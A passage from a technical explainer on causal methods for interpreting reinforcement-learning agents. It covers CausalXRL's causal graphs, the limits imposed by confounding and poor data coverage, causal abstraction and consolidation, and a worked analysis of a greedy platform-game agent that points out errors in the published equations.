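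Zhang and colleagues call their graphs surrogates for the policy's behaviour, meant to match what the agent does in the recorded games and not to recover its reasoning or the computations in its network. So the arrow from ranged to heavy soldiers means that when blue has more ranged soldiers, and the other features are the same, its number of heavy soldiers tends to grow less or to fall. It does not mean that the agent compared the two types and picked one.

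### Tests of the graphs

To test whether local graphs match behaviour, Zhang and colleagues ran trained agents for 200 episodes in each of four games and used the graphs to predict the agents' actions. Here the features were the game's own state variables plus the action. For each feature with an arrow into the action, a separate BART model predicted the action, and the program combined these predictions, giving more weight to those from stronger arrows. Zhang and colleagues compared the results with a linear model and a decision tree that used the state variables directly.

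| Game | Features | Linear model (% correct) | Decision tree (% correct) | CausalXRL (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5 | 94.1 | 91.4 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5 | 88.3 | 90.2 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3 | 80.3 | 86.0 |

CausalXRL did worse than the decision tree in CartPole, the simplest game, and better in the other three, with the largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite. The lead may come from BART rather than the causal graph, because BART combines many trees, which often predict better together than a single tree does. A fair comparison would be a BART model that used all the state variables and no graph, but Zhang and colleagues do not report one. They also tested only on moments when the graph had at least one arrow into the action, so the figures leave out moments when the graph offers no explanation.

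Predicting actions tests only for association, the first of Pearl's three kinds of question. A model can predict an agent's next move from a feature that is merely correlated with the real cause. Good accuracy shows that the graph summarizes the agent's usual play reasonably well, but not that changing a feature would change the move.

CausalXRL's speed advantage is clearer. Zhang and colleagues compared the time it takes to build the global graph with the times for PC and FCI, two established algorithms that use independence tests.

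| Game | PC (seconds) | FCI (seconds) | CausalXRL (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| LunarLander | 12.6 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| PongDuel | 23.2 | 8.7 | 0.5 |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 20.9 | 7.4 | 0.5 |

At this size, the difference is only seconds. It would matter more with dozens of features, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features (14 features make 182 ordered pairs), while the number of independence tests can grow much faster. Zhang and colleagues say that hundreds of variables would still challenge their method.

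The researchers also recruited eight experienced strategy game players, who averaged more than 1,000 hours of play. The participants looked at positions from MicroRTS and answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. In one condition, they saw the local causal graph but could not look at earlier positions. In the other, they could look back through the game and saw SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs, instead of the graph. Each person answered different questions in the two conditions. Participants gave 8 correct answers out of 8 with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it.

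Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory and say it was too small for statistical comparisons. Judging from the figures, each person answered one question per condition. Four people answered both correctly, and the other four answered only the question with the graph correctly. If the graph made no difference and the questions were equally hard, there would be a one in 16 chance that all four people with one correct answer got it on the question with the graph. One of the published questions asks which type of blue unit would be affected first if red had more heavy soldiers, and a participant might answer that by following an arrow on the screen. On five-point scales, participants gave the local graphs an average of 4.63 for helping them understand the agents and 4.75 for being consistent with the agents' strategies. These ratings are evidence that participants found the graphs convincing,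 but they can't show whether the graphs are correct because participants had no independent way to check the strategies.

### Causes missing from the record

Zhang and colleagues treat the estimates as causal effects by assuming that the features include every common cause, meaning anything that influences both features in a pair. In the small game with the coin and the chest, the guard is a common cause of the agent's action and the score. If the recordings include the action and the score but leave out the guard, the key seems to be worth 5 points more than the coin. Its real advantage, when the agent has to buy it in every level, is only 0.5 points.

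The error comes from using the wrong probability for the guard, as general formulas in da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, make clear. For the key, the two averages are:

- average score when the agent chooses the key = 8 × P(clear | key) − 1 × P(guarded | key) = 8 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 8
- average score under do(A = key) = 8 × P(clear) − 1 × P(guarded) = 8 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 3.5

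Bareinboim and colleagues prove that when a decision process may have hidden common causes, another process always exists that produces the same recorded transitions and average rewards but responds differently to interventions. More recordings of the same kind would therefore not distinguish the two processes.

Games seem a good place to make the assumption, because a researcher can record everything that the agent's network receives as input. Bareinboim and colleagues' formal condition for actions requires that the record include everything the policy uses, and that any randomness in the agent's choices be independent of the randomness in the rest of the game. A complete recording of a computer game can meet both requirements.

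CausalXRL gives up part of this advantage when it reduces 6,912 numbers to a few counts. Suppose the agent builds ranged soldiers whenever red's heavy soldiers march on its base. The march also leads to a battle in which some of the heavy soldiers die, whatever the agent builds. In the recordings, the number of ranged soldiers rises and the number of heavy soldiers falls, but the ranged soldiers didn't cause all of that fall. The common cause is the position of red's army, which is visible on the screen but missing from the counts. A researcher could add the distance between the armies as a feature and see whether the arrow from ranged to heavy soldiers gets weaker, though another common cause might still be missing.

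### Actions the agent never takes

Recording everything that a deterministic policy uses creates a different problem. The policy takes exactly one action in each state, so the action never varies between records of the same state. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On (2020)*, which is about learning policies from fixed data, describes such recordings as having poor coverage for this reason.

In the small game, the agent's play includes only two of the four combinations of state and action, and at least three models fit the recordings perfectly.

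| Model | Guarded, coin (recorded) | Clear, key (recorded) | Guarded, key (never recorded) | Clear, coin (never recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real game | 3 | 8 | −1 | 3 |
| Only the action matters | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the chest matters | 3 | 8 | 3 | 8 |

At a guarded chest, switching from the coin to the key lowers the score by 4 points in the real game, raises it by 5 in the second model and doesn't change it in the third. In the real game's graph, both the chest and the action have arrows to the score. The second model lacks the arrow from the chest, and the third lacks the arrow from the action.

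Here, Yu and colleagues' test indicates that neither the action nor the chest affects the score, although together they determine it completely. The test checks whether the score varies with the action when the state of the chest stays the same. The score doesn't vary, because the action doesn't either, so the graph has no arrow from the action to the score. It has no arrow from the chest to the score for the same reason. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure in the PC algorithm, which deletes real arrows when one variable is an exact function of another. Yu and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right graph excludes such cases by assuming that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph.

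Weighting the recordings doesn't solve the problem. A standard method for estimating how well another policy would have performed is to divide by the probability that the recorded agent took each action, so Bareinboim and colleagues require every such probability to be above zero. At a guarded chest, the probability of buying the key is exactly zero.

BART produces estimates for actions that the agent never took, but only by extrapolating. Hill and Su (2013), in *Assessing lack of common support in causal inference using Bayesian nonparametrics*, use simulated data on an educational programme to show how this can go wrong. The pupils in the programme had much higher earlier test scores than the others, so few pupils outside it were similar to the best of them. The programme raised the participants' results by 12.2 points on average. BART estimated 9.5, with a 95 per cent interval from 7.7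 to 11.8, which excludes the true value.

The intervals for individual pupils became much wider when there was nobody to compare them with, so Hill and Su propose discarding cases in which the model is far less certain about the option not taken than about the option taken. CausalXRL's published procedure has no such step. Its rule for drawing arrows offers some protection, because it omits an arrow when the range of estimates includes zero, as a wide range is likely to do. But a reader of the graph can't tell whether a missing arrow means there is no effect or that the agent never tried the alternative.

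Many trained agents choose their actions partly at random. The example graph in the *CausalXRL* presentation describes an agent trained with PPO, a common learning method whose policies usually give each action a probability. Such an agent sometimes takes its less favoured actions, but training tends to make them rarer, so the recordings contain the least data on the actions the agent has learned to avoid.

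In longer games, an agent's habits can also make one variable reveal the value of another. *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal indicating the correct goal. Reaching that goal earns +1, and reaching the other earns −1. A trained agent takes one path after a green signal and another after a purple one, so its location from then on reveals what the signal was. In recordings of its play, arriving at the green goal always brings +1. If an experimenter placed the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward would sometimes be +1 and sometimes −1.

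A graph fitted to these recordings could easily show the location as the only cause of the reward and leave out the signal. The agent can make the same mistake. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO and then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip from one path to the other. The agents could no longer choose the correct goal, because they had learned to go by their location and ignore the signal. On the original maze, an agent that remembers the signal and an agent that has forgotten it can take the same paths and get the same scores. Their recordings would then be identical, so no method that uses only those recordings could tell which strategy an agent uses.

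More varied experience reduced the problem in training. PPO agents continued to do well on the icy maze when random actions replaced 20 per cent of their own, but random noise was not enough in another game, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a door. Somebody studying a trained agent can similarly disturb its actions on purpose and record what happens, as *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* does.

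## Simplifying a causal model while keeping its interventions

A causal model of a game, whether written from the rules or learned from recordings, is usually too large to show an agent's strategy. Even the three-square corridor in basicgame needs thousands of variables. There are three main ways to make a model smaller, and the choice depends on which interventions a researcher wants to keep. Marginalization suits variables that nobody wants to intervene on. Causal abstraction suits questions about totals or groups, because it replaces many detailed variables with a few coarser ones. Consolidation suits variables that a researcher wants to intervene on but doesn't need to see.

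### Marginalization

Marginalization removes a variable by substituting its equation into the equations that use it. In the small game with the coin and the chest, the level generator's number L determines the state of the chest S, and S affects both the agent's action A and the score R. Removing S gives:

- A := coin if L < 0.5, otherwise key
- R := 3 if A = coin; 8 if A = key and L ≥ 0.5; −1 if A = key and L < 0.5

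This model produces the same actions and scores as the original in every level. It also gives the correct average for do(A = key), which is 3.5. But do(S = clear) is undefined, because the model has no equation for S that the intervention could replace. A researcher therefore loses the most direct way to see how the agent reacts to a clear chest.

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, proved that in two cases a marginalized model still predicts exactly what the allowed interventions do to the remaining variables. The first is when the removed variables affect nothing else in the model. The second is when the model has no cycles and no allowed intervention acts directly on the removed variables. Most of the variables in basicgame describe walls, so if no allowed intervention moves a wall, marginalization can remove all the wall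 variables by writing the level's layout into the avatar's equation.

### Causal abstraction

An abstraction relates a detailed model to a coarser one through two maps. The first, τ, turns each state of the detailed model into a state of the coarse one, for instance by adding up votes. The second, ω, translates each allowed intervention on the detailed model into an intervention on the coarse one. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the detailed one if, for every allowed intervention i,

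τ(P_detailed under do(i)) = P_coarse under do(ω(i)).

Here P is the probability distribution over a model's variables, and applying τ to it gives the distribution of the summaries. On the left, we intervene in the detailed model and then summarise the result. On the right, we translate the intervention and apply it to the coarse model. Both must give the same distribution, a property known as interventional consistency. Rubenstein and colleagues also require that if a second intervention in the detailed model only adds to a first, its translation under ω must not undo the translation of the first.

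*Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) illustrates the condition with 99 voters and two advertisements. The voters form three groups of 33, and everyone in a group has the same chance of being swayed by each advertisement. The coarse model keeps only the three group totals and the winner. Running an advertisement in the detailed model and adding up the votes gives the same distribution as running it in the coarse model, so the condition holds, but only because the allowed interventions are limited to the advertisements. Forcing voter 3 to vote yes has no obvious counterpart in the coarse model, which doesn't represent individual votes.

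Rubenstein and colleagues give a medical example of a summary that fails. Researchers once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which is harmful, and HDL, which is protective. A diet that raises LDL by 10 units and a diet that raises HDL by 10 units have the same effect on the total but opposite effects on the heart. Raising total cholesterol by 10 units therefore has no single effect on heart disease.

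The same problem can affect the counts of soldiers in CausalXRL. Suppose blue has one soldier beside the red base and another at home, and only the first can damage the base. The effect of setting the number of blue soldiers to one then depends on which soldier survives. For linear models, Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu (2024), in *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models*, express this as a rule about graphs. An arrow from one coarse variable to another requires every relevant detailed variable behind the first to influence at least one behind the second. The soldier at home breaks this rule because it cannot damage the base. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most definitions of abstraction do not cover such cases and propose a more general one that does.

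Beckers and Halpern object that exact transformations are too easy to find. Suppose every level of the small game has a guard and the only allowed intervention is to leave the game alone. A model with the equations A := coin and R := 3 is then an exact transformation of the original, although it contains nothing about what the agent does at a clear chest. Their first remedy is to require the condition to hold for every distribution of the exogenous variables, which rules this model out because some distributions produce levels without guards.

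A badly chosen ω can also hide a difference between two models. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, we can picture a switch that controls a door in the first model but has no connection to it in the second. If ω translates "set the switch" into "set the switch and the door to match", each model counts as a transformation of the other. They therefore let τ determine ω, which gives the stricter notion of τ-abstraction. They expect the most useful version in practice to be constructive abstraction, in which each coarse variable summarises a separate group of detailed variables and marginalization removes any left over. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) argues that even a τ-abstraction can fail to preserve a model's validity under interventions, and that modellers need to specify which real action each intervention represents.

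Some variables don't fit into any group. In an example from Schooltink and Zennaro, smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits in the lungs, which cause lung cancer and shortness of breath. If a researcher can't measure tar, dropping it is better than merging it with a neighbouring variable. The simplified model should then record that the two illnesses have a hidden common cause, since they will still tend to occur together in people with the same exposure to smoke and pollution. Merging tar with smoking would make it impossible to intervene on smoking and pollution independently, and merging it with lung cancer would turn lung cancer into a cause of shortness of breath.

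### Consolidation

In the consolidated model that Willig and colleagues define, a single function ρ computes the values of the variables that the researcher keeps:

kept variables := ρ(U, I)

U stands for the exogenous variables and I for the set of interventions applied, which may be empty. For every allowed I, the function must give the kept variables the same distribution as the original model does. It need not compute the removed variables.

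In the small game, suppose we remove S, keep A and R, and allow interventions only on S. The consolidated model is:

- A := coin if do(S = guarded) is in I, or if I is empty and L < 0.5; otherwise key
- R := 3 if A = coin, otherwise 8

The simplified model has no variable S, but we can still use it to work out what happens when we set the chest to clear. Including do(S = clear) in I gives a key and a score of 8 in every level, as in the original model. If we allow no interventions on S, the reference to do(S = guarded) drops out and consolidation reduces to marginalization.

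The score of −1 no longer appears, because this agent never buys a key at a guarded chest and none of the allowed interventions forces it to. This makes the equations shorter, but they can now give wrong answers. Replacing the equation for A with "key" would give a score of 8 in every level, whereas the true average is 3.5. Willig and colleagues warn against replacing a variable's equation in a consolidated model like this. Interventions must be made through I, and the answers are reliable only for those on the allowed list. To ask about do(A = key), we would have to add it to the list and consolidate again, which would bring back the case with −1.

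The definition guarantees that a consolidated model is correct, but not that it is simple. A suitable ρ always exists because ρ can run the entire original model internally. Any gain in readability has to come from rewriting ρ.

### The algorithm

Willig and colleagues set out the procedure for a model that a researcher has divided into parts, so that each part can have its own function:

1. Divide the endogenous variables into parts, list the allowed interventions and choose the variables of interest.
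2. In each part, keep the variables of interest and any others that a different part needs as inputs.
3. Find the part's inputs from outside and the allowed interventions that affect it.
4. Compose the part's equations into one function. If the allowed interventions include do(V = c), the equation for V becomes "c if do(V = c) is in I, otherwise the original equation".
5. Replace the function with the shortest one that always gives the same results.
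6. Join the parts together again.

Their worked example has one exogenous number, A, and seven endogenous variables, B to H. The variables of interest are C, F and H. The allowed interventions set D to true or false, or set G to false.

| Part | Original equations | After consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| E, F, G | E := A is divisible by 5; F := A is divisible by 10; G := E and F | F := A is divisible by 10; G := F, or false under do(G = false) |
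| B, C | B depends on A, and C depends on B | C := A ≤ 5 |
| D, H | D affects no other variable; H := C or G | H := C or G |

In the first part, F stays because it is of interest, and G stays because H depends on it. E disappears because any number divisible by 10 is also divisible by 5, so "E and F" is the same as F. In the second part, substitution removes B. Marginalization can remove D, along with the interventions on it, because D affects nothing else. Four of the seven endogenous variables remain. If A is 20, F and G are true, C is false and H is true. Under do(G = false), F stays true but H becomes false, as in the original model.

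The researcher can't divide the variables arbitrarily, because a program has to finish computing one part before it starts on a part that needs the results. For example, the positions of the agent and the guard chasing it each depend on the other's position at the previous tick. If all the agent's positions were in one part and all the guard's in another, the program could complete neither part first, because it would need the guard's position at tick 1 to find the agent's at tick 2, and the agent's at tick 2 to find the guard's at tick 3. Dividing the level by time avoids this, for example with ticks 1 to 50 in one part and ticks 51 to 100 in the other. Abstractions have a similar restriction. Schooltink and Zennaro require the graph of the groups to have no cycles, and Massidda and colleagues prove that in linear models the groups must follow the causal order of the coarse model.

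### A row of dominoes

Willig and colleagues introduce consolidation with a row of n dominoes. Let S_i be 1 if stone i falls and 0 if it stays up. Each variable after the first takes the value of the one before it, so S_2 := S_1, S_3 := S_2 and so on. The allowed interventions hold up a stone, do(S_i = 0), or push it over, do(S_i = 1). The only variable of interest is S_n, the state of the last stone.

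Without interventions, substitution gives S_n := S_1. Marginalization would stop there, and the resulting model could not represent a hand on the third stone. Consolidation adds the interventions back in:

S_n := x if do(S_i = x) is in I for some stone i; otherwise S_1

Under this equation, the last domino falls exactly when the first one does, unless somebody holds or pushes a domino. The original model has a condition for interventions at every domino, while this equation has only one condition and is the same for a row of any length. Only the list of allowed interventions depends on the number of dominoes.

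The equation relies on Willig and colleagues' assumption that only one intervention is active at a time. If somebody holds the third of five stones and pushes the fourth, the fifth falls, but the equation gives both 0 and 1 for it. Using the intervention nearest the end of the row solves this, because it overrides all those before it.

A second example applies the same idea over time to the wear of a milling machine's cutter. The cutter loses 15 per cent of its sharpness on an average day, and grinding it resets the sharpness to 1. The consolidated equation for sharpness on day t is 0.85^(t − t₀), where t₀ is the day of the most recent grinding, or 0 if there has been none. On day 24, the sharpness is about 0.14 if the cutter was last ground on day 12 and about 0.02 if it was never ground. One equation can replace the 24 daily steps because sharpness depends only on the time since the last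 grinding, or since day 0 if there has been none.

### Which structures get shorter

Dominoes are a chain, in which each variable affects the next. Chains tend to compress well when the later equations use little of the information they receive. Suppose an enemy can be on any of 100 squares, the next variable records only whether it is near or far, and the agent jumps if it is near. The composed equation needs to distinguish only two groups of squares. When the variables take a limited number of values, the last variable in a chain can't take more values than any variable before it. A chain disappears completely if one equation undoes another, as when a program converts a position from squares to pixels and back. Allowed interventions in the middle of a chain make it harder to compress, because each may need its own condition.

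A fork is a variable that affects two others. Removing it copies its equation into both, which can make the model longer. The copies also cause an error if the equation involves chance. Suppose an enemy moves left or right with equal probability, the agent dodges according to where the enemy went, and the game uses the enemy's position to check for a collision. If we remove the enemy's position, each copy of its equation draws its own random number. The copies disagree half the time, so the agent might dodge an enemy on the left while the game checks for one on the right.

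Willig and colleagues solve this by drawing the random number once, before anything else happens, and storing it as an exogenous variable, R. The enemy's equation becomes "left if R < 0.5, otherwise right", and both copies use the same R. This returns the model to the standard form of an SCM, in which all the randomness comes from exogenous variables. The two remaining variables now share an exogenous cause, so a simplified model that treated their inputs as independent would be wrong.

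In a collider, two or more variables affect the same one. Willig and colleagues consider this the most promising structure for compression, especially when the causes depend on the same variable. In the first part of their worked example, which has this structure, E and F both depend on A, and one of them turned out to be redundant.

They also consolidate a version of the firing squad, a standard example in the study of causality. A captain gives an order, a number of riflemen shoot, and a prisoner dies. The allowed interventions stop any combination of riflemen from shooting. With ten riflemen there are 1,024 combinations, but the consolidated model needs only one short equation, in which the prisoner lives if the captain gives no order or if somebody stops every rifleman. The equation is short because the riflemen are interchangeable. If each had a different chance of hitting, it would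 have to include each one separately.

Removing a variable can also add arrows to a graph. Willig and colleagues show that multiplying two matrices, which is how substitution works in linear models, can produce more non-zero entries than the two had between them. Their example corresponds to two causes that act on three effects through one middle variable. That graph has five arrows, but removing the middle variable makes it six, because each cause then needs its own arrow to each effect. With ten causes and ten effects, the number of arrows would rise from 20 to 100. A variable that many others act through is therefore often worth keeping, even if nobody is interested in the variable itself.

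### Limits of consolidation

The fifth step of the algorithm is to find the shortest equivalent function, but it doesn't give a method for doing so. Willig and colleagues measure length by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the function, and no algorithm can calculate this for every function. In practice, a person or an algebra program applies whatever simplifications they can find. Two people could consolidate the same model correctly and get equations of very different lengths, so a long result doesn't show that the agent's strategy is complicated.

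Allowing many interventions can also bring back the complexity that consolidation was supposed to remove. If we remove ten yes-or-no variables and allow any combination of interventions on them, each can be left alone, set to yes or set to no, which gives 3¹⁰ or 59,049 combinations. The domino and riflemen examples stay simple because most of the combinations have the same effect. When the effects differ, the function has to distinguish them, and it may be no shorter than the original equations. The researcher therefore has to decide which interventions matter before knowing the agent's strategy.

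Even a compact function may be hard to understand. Willig and colleagues acknowledge that consolidation replaces a meaningful graph with a function that may be a black box, which is one reason to consolidate only some parts of a model. All their examples, including the agent in the platform game, have short equations written by hand. Substituting a trained network with a million parameters into a game's equations produces another function with about a million parameters, and there is no reason to expect ordinary algebra to simplify it enough to state in a sentence. Nobody has shown that exact consolidation makes a trained network's policy readable.

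Finally, the definition requires the distributions to be exactly equal, which is unrealistic for noisy systems. The milling machine example already violates this requirement, because the machine's use varies randomly from day to day and Willig and colleagues replaced it with the average. If the days are independent, 0.85^(t − t₀) is the correct average sharpness, but the simplified model omits the spread around that average. Willig and colleagues suggest relaxing the definition so that the consolidated distribution may differ from the original by less than some small number ε.

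### Approximate and learned simplifications

Rubenstein and colleagues suggested that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables might be better than an accurate but complicated one. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) later developed this idea for τ-abstractions. Any definition that allows some inaccuracy must combine the errors from different interventions into one number, and the method chosen can determine whether a simplified model counts as accurate enough.

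Suppose the chest is clear in only 1 per cent of levels, and somebody simplifies the agent's policy to "always take the coin". The simplified policy is wrong in 1 per cent of levels without any intervention, and in all of them under do(S = clear). Now suppose that 99 of 100 allowed interventions leave the chest as it is and one clears it. If ε is 0.05, the average error of about 0.02 is acceptable but the worst error of 1 is not. Schooltink and Zennaro define the error of an abstraction as the worst case. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) combines errors over different environments as well as different interventions. The worst case is safer when looking for a hidden strategy, because the strategy may show up only in rare situations.

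*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) tests more than 30 ways of judging a simplified model. The tests used ten simulated systems with well-established explanations, along with deliberately broken versions of those explanations. Measures that compared only outputs or statistical patterns did not reliably distinguish the valid explanations from the broken ones. Causal measures did, but only if they also involved interventions on the variables that the simplified model leaves out. For example, if a simplified model of a game ignores the enemy, the researcher should move the enemy and check that nothing in the model changes. The paper proposes a measure that includes this check, the Causal Abstraction Error, which passed all the tests and in some cases needed only about 30 sampled interventions to stabilize.

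In the methods so far, a person has chosen what to keep. Other methods learn the coarse model from data, but they need strong assumptions. Massidda and colleagues' method learns the summary and both models, but it requires linear equations, noise that is not normally distributed, and some data recorded at both levels at once. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026) presents a method that needs only detailed measurements as data. It assumes that many detailed variables influence each other through a few hidden factors, like the two causes that acted on three effects through one intermediate variable. The method looks for these factors and uses them as the variables of the coarse model. To identify them, it also requires each factor to have some detailed variables that affect only that factor and some that only that factor affects. Saulus and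 colleagues tested the method on simulated systems with known answers. They also applied it to a neural network that does arithmetic, where they could judge the result only by inspection.

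## A worked example: the greedy agent in a platform game

Willig and colleagues apply consolidation to one game-playing agent, which must complete one level of a simple platform game. They did not train the agent but wrote its decision rules by hand, as equations for a possible rule-based agent, and they report no runs of the game. The equations therefore contained the greedy strategy from the start, so the example can only show whether simplifying them makes the strategy easier to see.

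### The level and its equations

The level contains a coin worth 3 points, a power-up worth 1, an enemy worth 9 and a finish flag worth 2. The agent needs the power-up to take on the enemy. Its score is 20 minus the time taken, plus the rewards it collects.

Even this level needs 36 variables. Ten are exogenous: the four rewards, the positions of the agent and the four items, and a setting that always makes the flag a target. The other 26 are endogenous and mix facts about the level, such as the distance to the coin, with steps in the agent's decision, such as whether the coin is worth the trip. Willig and colleagues concede that their main drawing of the graph is unreadable and put a larger one in an appendix.

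With the rewards filled in, these are the equations that matter most:

- cost of an item := 1 + 0.5 × distance to the item
- target_coin := true if the coin's cost is below 9
- target_powerup := true if the power-up's cost is below 1
- powered_up := target_powerup
- target_enemy := true if the enemy's cost is below 9 and powered_up is true
- target_flag := true

The equation for target_coin probably contains a mistake. It compares the coin's cost with the enemy's reward of 9, although the coin's own reward is 3. This makes no difference in this level, because every cost is below 2.

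The agent heads for the target with the highest reward. Four planning variables record its plan, one for each step, and each takes the value coin, power-up, enemy, flag or finished.

### From 26 equations to a plan of two steps

Every position is a point in a square with sides of length 1, so two things can be at most √2, or about 1.41, apart. The cost of an item therefore lies between 1 and about 1.71, and this is enough to work out what the agent does in every possible level:

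- The coin's cost is always below 9, so the coin is always a target.
- The power-up's cost would have to be below 1, but it is at least 1 even when the agent is standing on the power-up. The power-up is never a target.
- The agent is therefore never powered up.
- The enemy's cost is always below 9, but without the power-up the enemy is never a target.

Only the coin and the flag remain. The coin pays more, so the agent takes the coin and then goes to the flag.

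Willig and colleagues keep the four distances and the four planning variables, and consolidate everything else. They allow any combination of three interventions, each of which forbids the agent to target something: do(target_coin = 0), do(target_powerup = 0) and do(target_enemy = 0). With one correction, explained below, the consolidated equations are:

- step 1 := coin, or flag under do(target_coin = 0)
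- step 2 := flag, or finished under do(target_coin = 0)
- steps 3 and 4 := finished

Marginalization would give the same plan of coin and then flag, but without the parts about do(target_coin = 0).

The short equations also make it obvious that the distances don't matter. The original model computes a distance and a cost for every item, but the agent orders its targets by reward alone, so it would run past the flag to get a coin at the far end of the level.

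This depends on the size of the level. The model also has a variable for whether each item is near, meaning less than 3 units away. Everything in a square with sides of length 1 is near, so Willig and colleagues may have had a larger level in mind. In a larger level, the agent would ignore a coin 16 or more units away, because its cost would be at least 9, and the consolidated equations would have to include the distance to the coin. If the coin's cost had to be below its own reward of 3, the limit would be 4 units, so the slip in target_coin would start to matter. The power-up would still never be a target, because its cost is at least 1 at any distance.

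### Errors in the published equations

The correction is to step 2. The preprint's consolidated equation for this step reverses the two outcomes, giving "finished" normally and "flag" under do(target_coin = 0). An agent following it would stop after the coin without going to the flag, and an agent that couldn't have the coin would go to the flag twice. Willig and colleagues describe the agent as collecting the coin and then heading directly for the flag, which matches the corrected equation.

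The original equations in the appendix have a related problem, in both the conference supplement and the final paper. Under these equations, the agent goes to the flag only if the flag's reward is higher than that of every other target. The coin remains a target after the agent collects it, and its reward is 3 while the flag's is 2, so the agent never goes to the flag. This happens because the model has only one copy of each target variable, not one for each step of the plan.

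The obvious fix is to drop an item from the comparison once the agent has collected it. After the agent collects the coin, only the flag is left, so the agent goes there next.

| Equations | Plan without interventions | Plan under do(target_coin = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, as printed in the preprint | coin, finished | flag, flag, finished |
| Original, as printed in the appendix | coin, finished | flag, finished |
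| Original, dropping collected items | coin, flag, finished | flag, finished |

The equation for attacking the enemy contains another slip. The agent should attack if the enemy's reward is higher than the rewards of whichever of the coin, the power-up and the flag are targets. The printed equation lists the enemy instead of the coin, so the enemy's reward has to be higher than itself. This doesn't affect the published plan, in which the enemy is never a target, but it does affect what the model predicts for an agent that has the power-up.

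The finding that the agent ignores the power-up holds in every version, despite these errors. But the errors show the need to check a consolidated model against the original, even when the original is small. Three yes-or-no interventions have only eight combinations, so a short program could run both models under all eight in a few hundred random levels. It would find the disagreement at step 2 the first time it applied do(target_coin = 0).

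### Why this strategy is greedy

Suppose everything in the level is in a row. The agent starts at 0, the coin is at 0.2, the power-up at 0.4, the enemy at 0.6 and the flag at 1. The agent runs from the coin to the flag and passes the power-up and the enemy on the way.

Willig and colleagues give no equation for the time taken. If we assume that each leg of the journey takes as long as its cost, 1 + 0.5 × distance, then a plan that never turns back takes one unit of time for each stop plus 0.5 for the whole distance. The scores of some possible plans are:

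| Plan | Rewards | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 2 | 1.5 | 20.5 |
| Coin, flag | 5 | 2.5 | 22.5 |
| Coin, power-up, flag | 6 | 3.5 | 22.5 |
| Power-up, enemy, flag | 12 | 3.5 | 28.5 |
| Coin, power-up, enemy, flag | 15 | 4.5 | 30.5 |

The agent scores 22.5 and could have scored 30.5. Adding only the power-up to its plan gains nothing, because the one point it earns is offset by the one unit of time the stop takes. The agent therefore values the power-up itself correctly, but it ignores the 9 points that the power-up makes available, which makes its strategy greedy. The power-up plays the same role as the key in the small game with the coin and the chest.

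The same holds for every other arrangement in the square. The power-up and the enemy are worth 10 points together. A detour to both on the way from the coin to the flag adds two stops and at most about 3.41 units of distance, so it takes at most 2 + 0.5 × 3.41, or about 3.7, extra units of time. The longer plan is therefore always better by more than 6 points.

The agent's plan scores 25 minus its time and the full plan scores 35 minus its time, so the full plan is better whenever it takes less than 10 extra units of time. The missing equation matters because the greedy agent would score higher if a fight with the enemy took 12 units. Willig and colleagues call the policy both greedy and suboptimal, but only the greediness follows from the equations they print. Greedy choices can produce the best plan, as they did in the small game when every chest had a guard.

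### Where the evidence of greed is

The consolidated equations show that the agent skips the power-up, but not why. The reason is in the original equation for target_powerup, which compares the power-up's cost with its reward and doesn't include the enemy. Willig and colleagues also went back to the original equations after consolidating the model. They noticed the constant of 1 in the power-up's cost, which they suggest might represent the time lost in speeding up and slowing down.

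That constant determines what the agent does. Without it, the penalty for getting the power-up would be at most 0.71, less than the reward of 1, so the power-up would always be worth pursuing. The agent would be just as greedy, still judging the power-up by the power-up's reward alone, but an observer who saw it go after the power-up and then the enemy would probably conclude that it was planning ahead.

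A different choice of what to keep would have made the greed visible in the short equations. Willig and colleagues list the rewards as exogenous variables but give them fixed values, and the simplification uses these values. Suppose we leave the power-up's reward as an unknown number p and the enemy's reward as e, and keep target_powerup as a variable of interest. The consolidated equation is then:

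target_powerup := true if p > 1 + 0.5 × distance to the power-up, and do(target_powerup = 0) is not in force

This equation still fits on one line, and it shows two things that the published version does not. First, the published plan is fragile, because a power-up worth 1.2 points would attract the agent from up to 0.4 units away, and one worth 2 points would attract it from anywhere in the level. Second, e does not appear in the equation, as it would for an agent that planned ahead, so no increase in the enemy's reward would make this agent go for the power-up.

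### Questions that the allowed interventions rule out

Two of the three allowed interventions have no effect, because they forbid the agent from targeting the power-up and the enemy, and it never targets either. All three interventions only forbid things, so none of them can give the agent the power-up. We therefore can't use the consolidated equations to find out whether a powered-up agent would attack the enemy.

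This matters because an agent could skip the power-up for reasons other than greed. A second agent might plan ahead but never fight, perhaps because its designer told it to avoid enemies. It would value the power-up at only 1 point, since it has no use for it, and would skip it because the cost is at least 1. Its plan would be coin and then flag, and it would act the same as the greedy agent under all eight combinations of the allowed interventions. The two agents would therefore have identical consolidated equations for their plans. But to fix the greedy agent, the designer would have to make it take later rewards into account, whereas the second agent would have to stop avoiding the enemy.

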